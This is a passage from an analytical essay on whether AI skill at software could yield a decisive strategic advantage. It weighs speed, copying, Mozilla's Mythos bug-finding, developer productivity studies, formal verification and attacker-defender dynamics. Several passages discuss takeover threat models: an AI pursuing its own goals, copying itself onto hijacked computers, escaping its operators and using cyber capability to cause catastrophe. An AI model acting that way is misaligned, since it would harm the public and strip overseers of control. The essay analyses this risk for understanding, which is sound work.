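The Decisive Advantage Thesis supports only step 2. Skill with software supports that step only if an AI can turn the skill into power over people. Such skill has no bearing on step 3, because a system that verifies C libraries perfectly could have almost any goals. Danaher reaches a similar conclusion about Sotala's whole list of advantages. He thinks the advantages make a reasonable case, but that they also have to be "of the right kind".

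### The case for a decisive lead

Sotala calculated in 2012 that a mind only 10% faster than another would gain more than a month on it in a year. The agents that ported Bun had a far larger lead. They did in 11 days what Sumner thought would take three engineers a year.

Copying may matter even more. An engineer needs two decades or more of upbringing and education, while anyone with the files and enough hardware can copy a trained AI. Sotala estimated that one digital mind could run about 12,000 copies of itself on hijacked personal computers. He assumed that the mind was no better at hacking than the best malware writers of 2012, that it needed 10¹³ operations a second, and that personal computers had become a hundred times more powerful. The estimate is a poor guide to current systems, because the largest language models need specialised processors that most personal computers lack.

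But copies of one model share blind spots even more than human reviewers do, so a thousand copies may all miss the same fault.

Firefox provides some evidence about untiring attention. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that the company had found with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla had seen none that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. But according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, no human team could have found 271 so fast.

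On this evidence, the AI was ahead because it could read a lot of code carefully. This explanation fits Yudkowsky's comparison with a compiler better than his bolder idea that an AI could have a sense for code.

Mozilla also says it has found no category of vulnerability that people can find and the model can't. The model may still miss individual vulnerabilities within a category. Even the later Mythos 5 missed nearly half of the known bugs in Anthropic's blind test.

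Software controls banks, hospitals, power grids and weapons, so a lead in software could extend to all of these. Sotala argues that an AI could be dangerous without being better than people at everything, if it had what he calls a crucial capability, such as cyberwarfare, biological warfare or social manipulation. How much skill an AI would need depends on how good the defences are.

### People can use the same systems

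When Mozilla searched Firefox with Mythos, the model's lead over human researchers gave Mozilla an advantage over any attacker who lacked the model. If people can run the best systems, the contest is mostly between organisations with better and worse models, or more and less computing power.

Access to the best models is uneven. The Next Web reports that Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to a handful of organisations under Project Glasswing. Such a restriction keeps a model from attackers, but also from most software maintainers. Cost also limits access. OpenAI could spend $1.2 million searching the Linux kernel, which few volunteer projects could afford.

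Open models, which anyone can download and run, limit how long a lead lasts. In the tests on Iris, the open model Kimi K2.6 matched Claude Opus 4.7 on short proofs but often failed on long ones, where a lead is most important. How long open models take to catch up matters at least as much as the size of the gap. With a year's lead, the owners of a better model could repair a lot of code before attackers had anything similar, but a few weeks would be too short for that.

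More capable systems would strengthen the people who run them as long as those people stay in control. Proof checkers help them keep control, since a checker can verify a proof even from an untrusted system. But if an AI pursued its own goals, running more copies would strengthen the AI rather than its operators.

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, sorts expert opinion into three groups. The dominance doctrine predicts that whoever first builds AI far beyond human ability will control it and gain a decisive strategic advantage. The extinction doctrine predicts that AI will become just as powerful but that people will lose control of it. The replacement doctrine predicts that AI will take over many human tasks without giving anyone such an advantage. Under the first two doctrines, somebody or something gains a decisive lead even if other people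 can run slightly older models.

### Analysis is only part of the work

Amdahl's law applies to software projects as well as to AI research. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 60 go on analysing and writing code and 40 on everything else, such as talking to customers and deciding what to release. Even if an AI did the analysis and coding instantly, the other 40 days of work would remain, so the project could go at most 2.5 times as fast.

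John Gustafson replied in 1988 that people often use extra computing power to solve bigger problems instead of finishing the same one sooner. If the AI works ten times as fast as people and the team keeps to its 100 days, the AI can do 600 days' worth of analysis in the usual 60. The extra analysis is useful when it doesn't require more human decisions, for example when a proof covers more inputs, but less useful when it produces thousands of bug reports that people have to judge.

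Field studies suggest that the work left to people does limit the gains. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had set a target in June 2025 for each engineer to double their accepted pull requests (sets of changes submitted for review) within a year. The average number submitted per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. After allowing for changes that affected everyone at the company, they estimate that AI use multiplied each developer's output by about 1.5.

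The gain was about 44% in code collections started since 2022. In older ones it was 12%, too small to distinguish from chance. The original argument implies the opposite pattern, with the largest gains in large, old systems. The newer collections also used more modern technology, so age may not explain the difference.

Total submissions grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. The company did not undo a larger share of changes than before, but this measure misses many defects. He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound, because the company was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on spending.

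Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. The table shows their estimates for users of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

| What is counted | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
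| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Most of the gain disappears between writing code and releasing software. Demirer and colleagues examined four online stores and found that new apps became more common in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. The new apps may have been poor, or users may not have discovered them yet. The data don't show which, and they don't cover software that companies write for their own use.

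Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with further effort. Let θ be the percentage by which a stage's output rises when the previous stage's output rises by 1%. Let σ measure how easily either ingredient can replace the other, with 0 meaning that it can't do so at all. If σ is less than 1 and the effort at the later stage stays fixed, even unlimited output from the earlier stage multiplies the later stage's output by at most

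(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

With σ estimated at 0.25, the limit would be about 1.36 times if θ were 0.6. Amdahl's limit of 2.5 times is higher because under it, people who no longer have to write code can spend their time on the remaining work.

An earlier study, *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025), found a smaller effect. It estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but had raised programmers' output of code by only 3.6%. The study mostly predates agents, so it provides little evidence about current tools.

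All these limits apply only while people do the slow parts. The company that He and colleagues studied had already automated much of its reviewing, and a much more capable AI might plan, review and release software as well. The remaining delays would come from steps that faster thinking can't shorten, such as trials with real users. People could also insist on approving every change, but that would make them slower than competitors who didn't.

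### Finding one flaw or removing them all

Skill at finding faults helps both people who repair software and people who attack it. Mozilla argues that attackers have had the advantage because they need only one flaw and can spend months of expert labour looking for it. If AI makes every flaw easy to find, that labour gives them much less of an advantage. Mozilla adds that defects are finite, so defenders can eventually find them all.

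The software-verification company Galois draws the opposite conclusion in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*. It notes that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined, and asks what happens when attackers have similar tools. It also reports that attackers used Claude and GPT models to try to break into the water system of Monterrey, Mexico. Galois wants developers to prove that flaws are absent instead of fixing them one at a time. It has a commercial interest in this advice, just as Mozilla has an interest in people trusting Firefox.

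The last few flaws matter a lot. Suppose a program has 100 exploitable flaws and its defenders repair 90. If an attacker has an independent 10% chance of finding each of the remaining ten, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the defenders repair 99, that chance falls to 10%.

An attacker using the same model as the defenders would do worse than this, because the model would mostly find flaws that the defenders had already repaired. An attacker with a different model might do better, since Fuzzilli and BigSleep each found many faults in V8 that the other missed. Layers of protection also help the defenders, because an attacker usually has to combine a flaw in the Firefox code that displays web pages with another in the barrier that isolates each site. If the chance of finding each were 65%, the chance of finding both would be about 42%.

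A proof removes every flaw of the kind it covers, but proofs of large programs may take a great deal of work. The essay *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* argues from limited data that the work grows with the square of a program's length, so an AI that made proof a hundred times faster could handle programs only ten times as long. It therefore puts the practical limit at around a million lines even with such an AI, while the Linux kernel has over 40 million. The estimate relies heavily on the seL4 microkernel, and proving only that a program never crashes should take much less work.

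Defenders also have to get their repairs installed. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, provided they can deliver repairs to users quickly. Browsers normally update themselves, but operators of power stations and water plants can be reluctant to install even critical repairs, because they need to avoid interruptions. If an AI cut the time to write a repair from ten days to an hour, but a plant took 60 days to install it, the plant would be exposed for about 60 days instead of 70. Publishing a repair can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw.

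Verified replacements can spread even more slowly. Researchers spent ten years developing miTLS, a verified program for secure internet connections, but few people use it. Applications would have to be rewritten to use it in place of OpenSSL.

A much more capable AI might let defenders find every flaw in a program that stayed the same. Most programs keep changing, though, and Mozilla warns that AI-written code could outgrow human understanding, with bugs becoming more complex as fast as AI gets better at finding them. If attackers got the more capable system first, defenders would have to rely on what they had already proved and on keeping important machines off the network. A correct proof that no input can crash a program holds against any attacker, however intelligent, but an attacker could still look for a mistake in the proof's assumptions or persuade an employee to hand over a password.

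### What only the users know

Suppose a payroll program rounds every payment down to the nearest cent. An analyst can prove that it always does this, but the proof won't show whether it should. The answer may be in a contract, in the law, or only in the memory of a clerk who has dealt with complaints about the rounding. Brooks described this problem of specification.

Old business systems are especially difficult. Many banks and governments still use programs written in COBOL, a language from 1959, and the original programmers have often left. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* reports that researchers in the 1990s tried to define the language mathematically but covered only about 40% of it, partly because each supplier had its own version. According to the essay, AI is likely to help people write specifications, but "we need to know what we want".

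A more capable AI could learn much of this itself. FM-Agent already works out what functions are for by reading the code that calls them, and a better system could interview the payroll clerk, read thousands of old complaints and show the company several versions to choose from. But it could not discover a preference that nobody had formed. When employees and managers disagree about the rounding, somebody has to decide, and skill at analysis doesn't give the AI the authority to do so.

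Users' knowledge of what they want helps them keep a role in building software, but it does little to protect them from attack. An intruder can steal a company's payments without knowing how the company wants to round them, and an AI with goals of its own might disregard what the company wants.

### Prevailing over everyone else

World domination would require much more than better software. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* (Pimpale) defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability, and a plausible political will, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop one's own. By this definition, a country that could dominate others but would never do so lacks the advantage. In the late 1940s, when the United States had atomic weapons and the Soviet Union did not, some American officials favoured attacking first, but the idea never got beyond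 a planning exercise.

A victim's ability to strike back is another obstacle. A country whose banks and power grid had failed could still launch missiles from submarines, unless the software attack also disabled those missiles or the people who give the orders. Developing new weapons takes factories and physical experiments as well as intelligence, and secrets leak to rivals. Rivals who saw a decisive lead coming might also sabotage the leader's data centres before it got that far ahead.

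Pimpale thinks the speed of progress makes a large difference to whether the advantage would be decisive. If an AI went from human level to far beyond it in hours or weeks, its owner could be decades ahead before anyone else could react. If the same progress took months or years, as he expects from language models, several competitors would probably advance together and none would have an overwhelming lead.

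An attacker could do enormous harm without gaining anything. A "major strategic advantage", in Sotala's sense, requires only the ability to cause a catastrophe. A long failure of water and electricity supplies in many countries might qualify as one, even if the AI responsible also destroyed its own data centres.
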